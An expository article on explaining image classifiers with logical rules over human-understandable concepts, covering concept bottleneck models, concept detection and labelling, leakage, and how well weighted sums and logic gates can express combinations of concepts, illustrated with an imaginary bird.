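# Explaining Image Classifiers with Logical Rules over Human-Understandable Concepts

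## What a logical rule over concepts says about a classifier

An image classifier is a program that uses the pixels of a picture to assign it to a class, such as a species of bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the class using millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. The field of explainable AI tries to supply the reasons, and one branch of it writes them as logical rules over concepts. A concept is a named property that a person can recognise in an image, such as "striped" or "grey legs". It can be treated as present or absent, or given a degree between 0 and 1. A rule joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "grey legs and no wing bars, therefore this species".

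### A rule for one image and a rule for a class

Suppose a classifier separates photographs of the reed piper, an imaginary bird, from photographs of all other birds, and suppose it works from four concepts: grey legs, wing bars, a streaked breast and a long tail. For one photograph the four degrees are 0.92, 0.08, 0.71 and 0.35. Rounding at 0.5 turns them into present, absent, present, absent. The classifier assigns "reed piper", and the rule for this photograph is:

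grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars ∧ streaked_breast ∧ ¬long_tail → reed_piper

The sign ¬ means NOT (negation), and ∧ means AND (conjunction). Each item in a conjunction is a literal, which is a concept or its negation. An example-level rule is a conjunction of literals that explains the classifier's decision on a single image.

A rule for the whole class has to deal with every combination of concepts. Four concepts that are each present or absent give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the imaginary classifier assigns "reed piper" on six of them:

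| Grey legs | Wing bars | Streaked breast | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |

Each row is a conjunction of four literals. Joining the six with OR (written ∨, a disjunction) gives a class-level rule in disjunctive normal form, which simply means an OR of ANDs. It has 24 literals and is tedious to read. But the length of the tail never changes the outcome, and in the first four rows neither does the breast, so the rule shrinks to five literals:

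(grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars) ∨ (¬grey_legs ∧ wing_bars ∧ streaked_breast)

One could read the first half as the adult bird and the second half as the juvenile. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) points out that a table can always be turned into a formula this way, because any function of present-or-absent inputs has a disjunctive normal form, which standard algorithms shorten. The paper's tables come from data, though, so the formula is a guess for any combination that no photograph shows.

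The direction of the arrow also matters. "Grey legs and no wing bars, therefore reed piper" holds for the imaginary classifier, but the converse fails because juveniles have wing bars. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) treats the two directions as separate kinds of rule, each with its own training objective. It adds a third kind with a double arrow (↔), and its experiments concentrate on this one. The third kind is the most demanding, since the formula must be true of every reed piper and of nothing else.

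### What "first-order" adds

Papers in this area tend to call their output "first-order logic explanations". In propositional logic, the simpler system, the smallest unit is a whole statement that is true or false. First-order logic breaks statements into smaller parts, using a domain, which is the set of objects under discussion; variables such as x and y, which stand for any object in the domain; predicates, which apply to the objects; and two quantifiers, ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is at least one"). In the Notre Dame course that *Logic Lectures* (2017) reproduces, Kurt Gödel called predicates with one subject, such as "mortal", properties, and predicates with several subjects, such as "greater", relations. He remarked that most predicates of everyday language are relations.

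In first-order notation the class rule for the reed piper is:

∀x: (grey_legs(x) ∧ ¬wing_bars(x)) ∨ (¬grey_legs(x) ∧ wing_bars(x) ∧ streaked_breast(x)) ↔ reed_piper(x)

Most published "first-order" explanations of classifiers, including those of Barbiero and colleagues and Ciravegna and colleagues, have one variable, which ranges over images, and every predicate is a property of an image. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), which uses logical constraints to flag inputs unlike the training data, states explicitly that its method needs only "for every" statements over one-place predicates and functions because it considers single inputs.

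A quantified rule with one variable adds little to propositional logic. Replacing x with a particular photograph gives the propositional rule, so checking the quantified rule on a thousand photographs means evaluating the propositional rule a thousand times. The quantifier ∀ adds the claim that the rule also holds for images nobody has tried yet. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) identifies the ability to substitute new objects for a variable as the difference between the two logics, and by that standard a one-variable rule is more than a list of facts about known images. But it can express only the combinations of concepts that AND, OR and NOT already could. Ciravegna and colleagues often omit the quantifier and the variable when they print a rule, without any loss to the reader.

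A rule that only states which parts an image contains cannot capture a class that depends on how those parts are arranged. If the mouth in a picture of a face is moved up to the forehead, the predicates has_nose(x), has_mouth(x) and has_eyes(x) remain true, so no formula built from them can separate the scrambled face from a proper one. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) extracted a rule from a trained network that can separate them. Under this rule, image F is a face if it contains a nose A and a mouth B, A is above B, and some further part C is above A. The rule needs four variables, one for the image and three for its parts.

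In *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) measured how much restricting rules to one variable reduces performance. One task used pictures of rock-paper-scissors hands, where a player's result depends on what the opponent shows. Another used pictures of the Tower of Hanoi, where the correct place for a disk depends on the disks above and below it. The Deep Concept Reasoner, which learns rules about one object at a time, scored 64 on the first task and 55 on the second, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A version whose rules have extra variables ("v wins if v shows paper and there is a u that shows rock") scored 99 and 100.

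Declaring nose_above_mouth(x) a property of the image makes the rule propositional again. But with four spatial relations and ten kinds of part, this adds 4 × 10 × 9 = 360 concepts, which someone has to specify in advance. Barbiero and colleagues tested a similar approach, a "flat" model that takes every property of every object and every relation between objects as a separate input. It scored 83 on the Hanoi task but did no better than guessing on rock-paper-scissors, which they attribute to its linear last step. On the larger datasets, it did not finish within the time limit. It also failed on towers with just one more disk than those in training.

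### What a list of important concepts leaves out

More common than rules are scores: a ranked list of the concepts that mattered most, or a heat map over the pixels. The objection of Barbiero and colleagues to scores is that they do not explain how a network puts features together. A case with two concepts makes this concrete. Let one classifier assign the class when exactly one of grey legs and wing bars is present, and let another assign it when both or neither are. The two disagree on every photograph. Yet in both of them, changing either concept always reverses the decision, so a score that counts reversals gives each concept the maximum in both. Signed scores fare no better: averaged over the four combinations, adding grey legs favours the class as often as it counts against it, and the score is zero in both classifiers. The rules, by contrast, are visibly different:

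(grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars) ∨ (¬grey_legs ∧ wing_bars)

(grey_legs ∧ wing_bars) ∨ (¬grey_legs ∧ ¬wing_bars)

This is a concept interaction, a case where the effect of one concept depends on whether another is present.

Heat maps lose more information. According to Rabold and colleagues, highlighting can only show that certain pieces of an image matter together. Highlighting an eye does not show whether the lids are tight, a sign of pain, or wide open, a sign of being startled. Highlighting the flower in someone's hand does not show that the person counts as harmless because the hand holds no weapon. Highlighting windows does not distinguish a tower, with its windows one above the other, from a bungalow, with its windows side by side. A propositional rule can express the state of the eyelids and the absence of a weapon, but a rule about the arrangement of the windows needs relations.

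In exchange, rules lose the degree to which a concept is present. After rounding, degrees of 0.51 and 0.99 for "streaked breast" become the same literal, whereas a score could have distinguished them.

### Concept bottleneck models and intervention

A rule over concepts needs concept values, which an ordinary network doesn't produce when it classifies an image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that does produce them. A concept bottleneck model has the form f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts from the image x, and f predicts the class from those predictions alone. In their bird model, g predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes from a photograph, and f uses them to choose among 200 species. The training data must therefore include labels for the concepts as well as the species. The best bottleneck model got about 20% of the species wrong,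 compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, still divides interpretable models into a step that encodes concepts and a step that composes them into a prediction, with a shared network before both. He notes that the composing step is a plain linear model in most of this work. A logical rule is a less common choice for that step.

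Since f receives only the concepts, a user can overwrite one of them, which is called an intervention, and see whether the prediction changes. Suppose a shadow falls across the wing of an adult reed piper, and g gives wing bars a degree of 0.6. Grey legs and wing bars then both count as present, so neither half of the class rule holds and the prediction is "other bird". If an ornithologist sets wing bars to 0, the prediction changes to "reed piper".

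Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. In their example, swelling predicts knee arthritis well, so correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its grading of the disease even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

The bottleneck makes this change clean because f receives only the concepts. If f also receives the image through a side channel, information about the overwritten concept can still reach it. For an ordinary trained network, the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the network's internal activations. A probe may detect wing bars well and still leave it unclear how to change the activations so that only wing bars disappear. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues also found that probes detected concepts less accurately, with an average concept error of about 9%, compared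 with 3% for the bottleneck models.

### Extracted and executed rules

A developer can explain an existing classifier or build one that is interpretable from the start. Ciravegna and colleagues do both with the same type of network. They either train it on class labels and use it as the classifier, or train it to copy another model's outputs and run it alongside that model as an explainer.

In the built-in version, the network computes its prediction by multiplication and addition, without using a rule. A separate procedure then tabulates the network's inputs and outputs and writes a formula that summarises what the network does. This formula is an extracted rule. An executed rule is one that the model itself evaluates to reach its prediction. The Deep Concept Reasoner, for example, composes a rule from the concepts and outputs that rule's truth value.

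Ciravegna and colleagues write that explanations extracted from an interpretable-by-design network will match its predictions perfectly, which seems too strong given their own method. The extraction rounds the concept degrees, but the network receives them unrounded, so it can accept one photograph and reject another that falls in the same row of the table. No formula over the rounded concepts can agree with the network on both. They also suggest keeping only the most frequent conjunctions to avoid fitting outliers, which leaves some decisions without a rule. Executed rules don't have this mismatch with the predictions, but they still depend on g, which may compute "wing bars" from something other than the wings.

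### True of the class or true of the classifier

*Logic Explained Networks* includes the example formula snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf. The formula is false about real wolves, but it may exactly describe a classifier whose training photographs showed wolves in winter forests. In that case it is very useful, because it reveals a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not in general. People who judge explanations by whether they sound sensible would reject this one.

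A rule can also be true of the birds but describe the classifier poorly. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so that one species always appeared, for example, on a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds. A standard network then got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models about 48%. A field guide's rule for any of those species was still true after the shuffle, but it poorly described how the standard network had been classifying them.

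Ciravegna and colleagues write the same formula, with a class predicate on one side of the double arrow, whether their network is the classifier or explains another model. In the first case, the predicate stands for membership of the class. In the second, it stands for the other model's output. A reader who sees a score for a rule therefore has to find out what the rule was compared with. Agreement with human labels shows that the rule is true of the class, while agreement with the classifier's outputs, called fidelity, shows that it is true of the classifier.

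*PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) is a software library for extracting such rules. Its worked example trains a network on the four rows of "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", extracts the formula (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁), and tests it against the training labels. If the network has learned all four rows without error, testing the formula against the network's outputs would give the same number. The two tests give different results when a classifier gets a fifth of its birds wrong, since a rule that is right about every bird matches all the labels but contradicts the classifier on each mistake.

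## Choosing the concepts and detecting them in images

A rule can mention only concepts that somebody has listed and that a detector can find in an image. A reader can't tell from the finished rule whether either step went wrong. For example, "grey legs and no wing bars" reads the same whether the wing-bar detector is excellent or nearly useless.

### Attributes annotated by people

Most research on concept bottleneck models uses CUB-200-2011 (CUB), the collection of 11,788 bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. For each photograph, a crowdworker marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as present or absent. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy. Each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and some workers ticked "red belly" where others ticked "rufous". So they replaced each label with the majority label for the species. If more than half of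 the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", for example, all of them get that label. They then dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left the 112 that their model predicts.

Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that here too, all images of one kind of animal share the same attribute values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) reports that some attributes describe behaviour and habitat. A photograph may not show these.

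Voting can erase real differences within a class, such as those between adult and juvenile reed pipers. If most reed piper photographs show adults, the vote labels every juvenile as having grey legs and no wing bars. The juvenile half of the class rule then disappears, because no table built from these labels contains the juvenile combination of concepts. The grey-legs detector is also trained on juveniles that are labelled grey-legged but whose legs are visibly another colour. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) warns that voting can harm fairness in some cases, presumably because it overrides the labels of minorities within a class in the same way.

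In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the voted labels match the photographs on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% where the annotator was most certain, so careless annotation is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatches. A detector that relied only on what is visible should therefore match the voted labels about 82% of the time, but the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues match them about 97% of the time. These models probably recognise the species and then output whatever is typical of it, including legs that are hidden in the grass.

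To find out which parts of an image such detectors use, Saralajew and colleagues built one that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. When they trained it on voted labels, its best patch was near the correct part of the bird 80% of the time for head concepts, but only 18% of the time for body concepts. It mostly used the head, which is very distinctive of the species, to predict the wings, body and tail. When they trained it on the original labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but tail and leg concepts were still at only 8% and 4%.

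### Concepts carried over from another dataset

Annotating medical images requires specialists, so researchers reuse annotations where they can. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted rules for a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. The network's training images, from the HAM10000 dataset, have no concept labels, so they took eight concepts from Derm7pt, a dataset that does have them. These include "blue-whitish veil" and "irregular streaks".

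The transfer goes through the network's own internal representation. The network turns each Derm7pt image into a vector Φ(x). For each concept, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two groups of points by a flat boundary) separates the vectors of images that have the concept from those of images that lack it. Let q be the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The concept's value for any new image, including one from HAM10000, is then

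c = ⟨Φ(x), q⟩ / ‖q‖²

which measures how far the image's vector extends along q.

This requires no new annotation, but without concept labels on HAM10000 nobody can check the detectors on the images that the rules are about. When Ghosh and colleagues moved the lesion classifier from HAM10000 to a third collection of skin images, SIIM-ISIC, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.85. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The concept detectors' AUROC could fall as much or more when they are moved between collections.

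Hospitals also already have text about their images. Ghosh and colleagues took their concepts for 220,763 chest X-rays from annotations that software had extracted from radiology reports.

### Concepts computed from text

A vision-language model such as CLIP can detect concepts without any labelled images. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions, and its image and text encoders output vectors in the same space. The vector for a picture of a striped animal should be close to the vector for the phrase "a photo of something striped". To get a vector for a concept, one puts its name into several caption templates, encodes the resulting captions and averages their vectors. An image's score for the concept is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the concept's, known as their cosine similarity.

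That works for CLIP's own image vectors. A classifier trained separately has a different space, often with a different number of dimensions. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed that a linear map is usually enough to connect the two. They passed the ImageNet training photographs through both networks and chose a matrix W and a vector b to minimise the average of

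‖Wᵀf(x) + b − CLIP(x)‖²

where f(x) is the classifier's vector for image x and CLIP(x) is CLIP's. After that, any new concept costs one pass through the text encoder.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the method on RIVAL10, a dataset with 28 annotated attributes, and used the labels only for checking. The average AUROC was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. A linear classifier on the method's attribute scores reached 93.8% accuracy, against 94.5% for one that received the true attributes. But most of the networks barely beat chance at recognising digits through the map. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that a network trained on ImageNet may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another. If so, the failure is evidence about the classifier, because the map can only pass on what the classifier represents. The map may also confuse concepts, since a least-squares fit uses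 any feature that predicts CLIP's vectors on the training photographs.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) still use this method in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, but they learn a map in each direction so that they can also erase a concept and return the altered vector to the classifier. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a known defect that they correct by subtracting each set's mean from its vectors.

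None of this produces the list of concepts, but a language model can supply that too. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) used 143 concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. GPT-3 generated the concepts, and CLIP labeled which images showed them. Almudévar and colleagues report concept accuracies of about 85% on this dataset, but these measure agreement with CLIP, since no person checked the labels against the images.

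A list can also omit concepts that the classifier uses. Given only the class name "wolf", a language model will probably list fur and pointed ears but may omit the snow behind the wolves. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a vision-language model alongside the language model to make a separate list for each image and its predicted class. These lists may include the snow, but they are awkward for a class-level rule, which needs one vocabulary for all its images. Some methods avoid lists by naming the filters that a network has already learned.

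### From a score to true or false

All these detectors output numbers, and a rule needs "present" or "absent". For degrees between 0 and 1 the usual cut-off is 0.5, though nothing makes 0.5 right for every concept. Take the adult reed piper with a shadow across its wing, and try two cut-offs:

| Concept | Degree | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs | 0.92 | present | present |
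| Wing bars | 0.60 | present | absent |
| Streaked breast | 0.71 | present | present |
| Long tail | 0.35 | absent | absent |
| Decision by the class rule | | other bird | reed piper |

The higher cut-off removes the error that the shadow caused. But a different species, with grey legs and real wing bars, could have the same degrees when photographed in poor light. With a cut-off of 0.7, the rule would misclassify it as a reed piper.

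Raising a detector's cut-off reduces false detections of a concept but increases missed ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show wing bars. At a cut-off of 0.5, the detector misses 20 of them and falsely detects wing bars in 80 other photographs. At 0.7, it misses 60 and falsely detects 16. The literal wing_bars becomes more reliable, going from wrong on 31% of the photographs where it holds (80 of 260) to 10% (16 of 156). The literal ¬wing_bars becomes less reliable, going from 2.7% wrong (20 of 740) to 7.1% (60 of 844). Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92.4%, so tuning for accuracy would favour 0.7 even though it harms a rule that uses only the negation, and such errors accumulate in a long conjunction.

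Text-derived scores have no natural midpoint. For image search, Moayeri and colleagues required a similarity at least three standard deviations above the concept's average. This works for finding rare images, but in a rule it would make nearly every concept absent from nearly every image. Canizales and colleagues use the sign of the centred cosine, so "present" means roughly "more like the caption than the average image is". If almost every image in a collection contains grass, this method would label those with slightly less of it as having none.

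### What a negated concept can mean

When a negated concept such as ¬wing_bars is true, the bird often still has the feature, but the photograph doesn't show it or the detector missed it. For example, a photograph taken from the front may hide the wings.

The annotators of CUB could record this difference because they rated their certainty from 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely"). The usual 112 yes-or-no concepts omit these ratings. Saralajew and colleagues kept some of this information by weighting labels in training, from 0.1 for the least certain to 1 for the most certain, but their detector still has to output a score for a wing that is out of view.

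In medicine, the ambiguity could do harm. The chest X-rays in the CheXpert dataset have labels for 14 observations, each positive, negative or uncertain. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) turned both "negative" and "uncertain" into 0. A rule learned from these labels that contains "no fracture" also covers patients whose label for fracture was "uncertain".

Moayeri and colleagues report that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negations, so a text-derived concept such as "a bird without wing bars" may not encode the absence of wing bars. They instead define NOT as a similarity below a cut-off, so it means "not detected". CLIP's trouble with negation casts some doubt on the CIFAR-10 labels, which come from comparing each image with an attribute and with the attribute's negative counterpart. If the counterpart is phrased with "no" or "not", the difference between the two text vectors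 may barely reflect the negation.

### Discarding concepts that are hard to detect

Ghosh and colleagues let a concept into their rules only if its detector reaches 0.7 in accuracy or AUROC on validation images, which are kept out of training. The choice of measure matters because a detector can reach 0.7 in accuracy but not in AUROC. If one photograph in ten shows wing bars, a detector that always outputs "absent" is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a standard bottleneck model on CUB's labels for each photograph, its average concept accuracy was 80%, but its average AUROC was 0.64.

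The threshold is also less useful when the labels are poor. If every bird of a species has the same labels, a wing detector can easily pass the threshold by identifying the species from the head.

Ghosh and colleagues also used the threshold to check a repair. Their network told water birds from land birds partly by the background, and its rules included "forest". After they retrained it to remove background information, the accuracy of the detectors for background concepts fell well below 70%, and the new rules contained none of those concepts. The retraining seems to have removed the information, but a threshold can also hide a shortcut, because a background concept detected with 65% accuracy is left out of the rules even if the classifier still uses it.

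### Leakage

Even an accurate detector's scores can contain information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the grey-legs detector gives 0.97 to grey-legged birds standing among reeds and 0.88 to grey-legged birds elsewhere. Both scores correctly indicate that grey legs are present, but a network that computes the class from unrounded scores can use the difference to recognise a reed bed. The rule extracted from that network will include only grey legs, not the reeds.

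Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the way concept bottleneck models are trained. Training requires that concept j can be predicted from component zⱼ of the model's representation, but it doesn't prevent zⱼ from containing other information. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the entire image and still meet the requirement. When the listed concepts do not fully determine the class, which is usually the case, training for class accuracy encourages zⱼ to encode any extra information that helps predict the class.

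Their experiments hide some known properties of the images from the model and then look for them in its representation. In MPI3D, a set of synthetic images, the task is to name an object's shape. The model receives labels for colour, size, camera height and background colour, but not for the object's horizontal position, which helps to determine the shape in the version they used. One small network then tries to predict the position from the true concepts alone, and another from the concepts plus the representation z. The leakage score is the share of the uncertainty about the hidden property that z removes beyond what the concepts already explain:

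leakage = [H(N | C) − H(N | C, Z)] / H(N)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, N is the hidden property, and C stands for the concepts. A score of 0 means z adds no information.

For the remedy, which they call a minimal concept bottleneck model, Almudévar and colleagues add noise to the representation and a penalty to the training objective. The penalty for a yes-or-no concept is γ(zⱼ − tⱼ)², where the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This pushes all images with grey legs towards the same value, reeds or no reeds. The weight γ sets how hard it pushes. The table shows percentages for the strongest setting they tried:

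| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, bottleneck model | Leakage, minimal model | Class accuracy, bottleneck model | Class accuracy, minimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

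Results on the synthetic datasets (Shapes3D, for example, shows simple objects in a coloured room) support the argument convincingly. The bottleneck model predicted the shape almost perfectly from concepts that do not determine it. It also retained some information about the object's vertical position, which is irrelevant to the shape. The minimal model removed both kinds of extra information, and its accuracy fell sharply. Almudévar and colleagues say this loss should not count against their model, because the concepts don't contain enough information to justify the higher accuracy. That seems right for MPI3D, where a variant that predicts the class from rounded concepts scored 24.2%, almost the same as the minimal model.

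The remedy helps much less on photographs. Leakage barely changes on CIFAR-10, and the improvement on CUB is about as large as the variation between training runs. The low leakage scores on CUB and AwA2 aren't very reassuring either. If all images of a species share their labels, the visible concepts nearly identify the species and so nearly determine the hidden ones, which leaves little for z to add. Even a low leakage score can matter a lot. On Shapes3D, the model still got every shape right when the weakest penalty reduced leakage to 2.5%, and its accuracy fell to 32% when leakage was 0.2%.

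The penalty only slightly reduces concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB. It also makes user corrections more reliable. In standard bottleneck models, setting many concepts to their true values sometimes increased errors because it also overwrote the leaked information. Someone still has to choose γ without being able to measure the leakage, because the hidden properties are unknown in a real application.

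Rounding the scores turns 0.97 and 0.88 into the same literal, but it doesn't solve the problem. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on CUB by predicting the species from a standard bottleneck model's concept scores. With voted labels, they got 69.0% right from the raw scores and 68.5% from the rounded ones. Rounding removes little here because a pattern of 112 yes-or-no values is enough to identify the species. With labels for each photograph, the rounded scores gave 52%, while the best classifier they trained on the annotators' own answers, the supposedly true concept values, reached only 37.5%.

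Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the accuracy above what the best possible predictor could get from the true concepts. By that definition, the rounded scores leak about 15 percentage points. This estimate is rough, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge, because the annotations are noisy and a model may detect real evidence that a crowdworker missed. But most of the extra information seems to come from outside the part of the bird that the concept names. When they trained detectors on voted labels and restricted them to patches of 33 pixels, the species accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, and with patches of 9 pixels it fell to 16%. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% and then 76.2%, because a very small patch cannot show a shape or a pattern.

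They also blurred the relevant part of the bird in images given to a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept by a vector. The affected concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. In those cases, a rule over the concept scores would have shown the same literals before and after the blurring, even though the prediction had changed.

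Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, and they ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Rule-based explanations need at least this check, because the reader has only the rule's words to go on. Kalampalikis and colleagues try to keep the extra information separate. Their model lets a designer specify which concepts may influence which class, and an optional side channel carries information the concepts lack. This reduces the pressure to encode extra information in the concepts, but the information in the side channel has no name that a rule could use.

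## Choosing how to express the way concepts combine

Once the detectors have listed which concepts are present in a photograph and which are absent, the model has to use that list to choose a class. Most concept models use a weighted sum. Each concept has a number for each class, and the model adds up the numbers of the concepts that are present and picks the class with the highest total. The rule for the reed piper used an OR of conjunctions instead. A rule can also require "at least M of these N concepts", or exactly one of two (exclusive or, written XOR or ⊕), and a model can hold several simple formulas and pick one for each image. The choice limits what an explanation can express and determines how much one wrongly detected concept affects the prediction.

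### Rules as polynomials

All these forms become arithmetic expressions if 1 stands for "present" and 0 for "absent". NOT a is 1 − a, and a AND b is the product ab, which is 1 only when both are 1. a OR b means that a and b are not both absent, which gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab. a XOR b is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab.

| Rule | Polynomial | Weighted sum with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
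| NOT a | 1 − a | −a > −0.5 |
| a AND b | ab | a + b > 1.5 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | a + b > 0.5 |
| a AND NOT b | a − ab | a − b > 0.5 |
| at least 2 of a, b, c | ab + ac + bc − 2abc | a + b + c > 1.5 |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | impossible |

The product terms represent interactions between concepts. In a + b − 2ab, adding concept a changes the value by 1 − 2b, which is +1 if b is absent and −1 if b is present. A weighted sum such as 2a − 3b has no product terms, so adding a always increases the value by 2.

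With g for grey legs, w for wing bars and s for a streaked breast, the reed piper's class rule is g(1 − w) + (1 − g)ws, or

g − gw + ws − gws

The two halves can be added because no bird satisfies both. Every Boolean rule has exactly one polynomial of this kind, so multiplying out shows whether two rules that look different are equivalent. The long version of the reed piper's rule, with 24 literals, also gives this polynomial because the terms for the tail cancel.

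Equivalent logical forms can differ greatly in length. "At least 5 of these 10 concepts" takes one line as a count, but writing it as an OR of ANDs takes 252 conjunctions of five concepts each. In the same OR of ANDs form, XOR over ten concepts, which is true when an odd number of them are present, takes 512 conjunctions of ten literals each.

### What a weighted sum can decide

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) calls a linear combination of concepts "inherently limiting". Ghosh and colleagues (2023) similarly object that most concept models "do not model the interaction between concepts". This is true of the weighted sum itself, but not of the decision, because applying a threshold makes the concepts interact. With the rule a + b > 1.5, for example, adding a changes the decision only if b is present. The table above gives a threshold for every rule except XOR.

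XOR really is out of reach. Suppose a weighted sum gives concept a the weight u and concept b the weight v, and accepts an image when the total exceeds t. The four rows then require:

| a | b | a XOR b | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | yes | u > t |
| 0 | 1 | yes | v > t |
| 1 | 1 | no | u + v ≤ t |

Adding the two middle rows gives u + v > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so u + v > t. This contradicts the last row, so no weights satisfy all four rows.

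The reed piper is an example of this problem. Among birds with a streaked breast, its rule accepts those with either grey legs (g) or wing bars (w), but not both. The weighted sum g − w > 0.5 gets seven of the eight combinations of the three concepts right and misses only the juveniles. If 3% of reed piper photographs show juveniles, accuracy barely drops, but the explanation omits the juvenile plumage.

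A weighted sum also can't express some rules that contain no XOR. For (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d), the weights of a and b must add up to more than the threshold t, and so must those of c and d. But the weights of a and c must add up to at most t, and so must those of b and d. The first two requirements put the sum of all four weights above 2t and the last two put it at or below 2t, so no weights can satisfy them all.

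In practice, XOR is rarer than it seems. Vemuri and colleagues give the arctic fox as an example of XOR because its fur is white or brown depending on its environment. A weighted sum would fail here only if an animal with both colours belonged to another class. But an arctic fox halfway through its moult has both colours, so OR is the better description, and a weighted sum can handle OR.

Having more than two classes also helps. Suppose birds with neither concept belong to species A, birds with exactly one to species X, and birds with both to species B. If the totals are 0.5 − a − b for A, 0 for X and a + b − 1.5 for B, the correct species always has the highest total. The weighted sum fails only if the birds with neither concept and the birds with both belong to the same rival class, as they do when the choice is "reed piper or other bird".

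The usual datasets hardly test how well a method expresses combinations of concepts, because all images of a class share the same concept labels in AwA2 and, after the majority vote, in CUB. As long as these label patterns differ between classes and the detectors make no mistakes, a weighted sum can identify the class without any interaction between concepts. It can count the concepts on which an image agrees with each class's pattern, and the count is highest for the class whose pattern matches exactly.

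### Adding products of pairs

Vemuri and colleagues insert a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the weighted sum. Each unit in this layer takes two concepts, a and b. Training sets a weight in each unit for each of the 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no inputs, and the unit outputs the largest weighted result. Since any such rule can be written as p + qa + rb + sab, where p, q, r and s are constants, the model amounts to a weighted sum of the concepts and some products of pairs of concepts.

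On artificial data that follow known rules, the gates produce short answers. For XOR over three concepts the model learned c₁ ⊕ c₂ ⊕ c₃ with 48 parameters, while the Deep Concept Reasoner, which has only AND, OR and NOT, used 783 parameters and wrote out an OR of conjunctions. On photographs, accuracy on validation images was higher than with a plain weighted sum, though the comparison with an ordinary small neural network on the same concepts complicates the picture:

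| Dataset | Weighted sum | Small neural network | Logic gates | Gates, 8 types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 75.2 | 72.6 | 81.1 | 63.3 |
| AwA2 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 59.5 |

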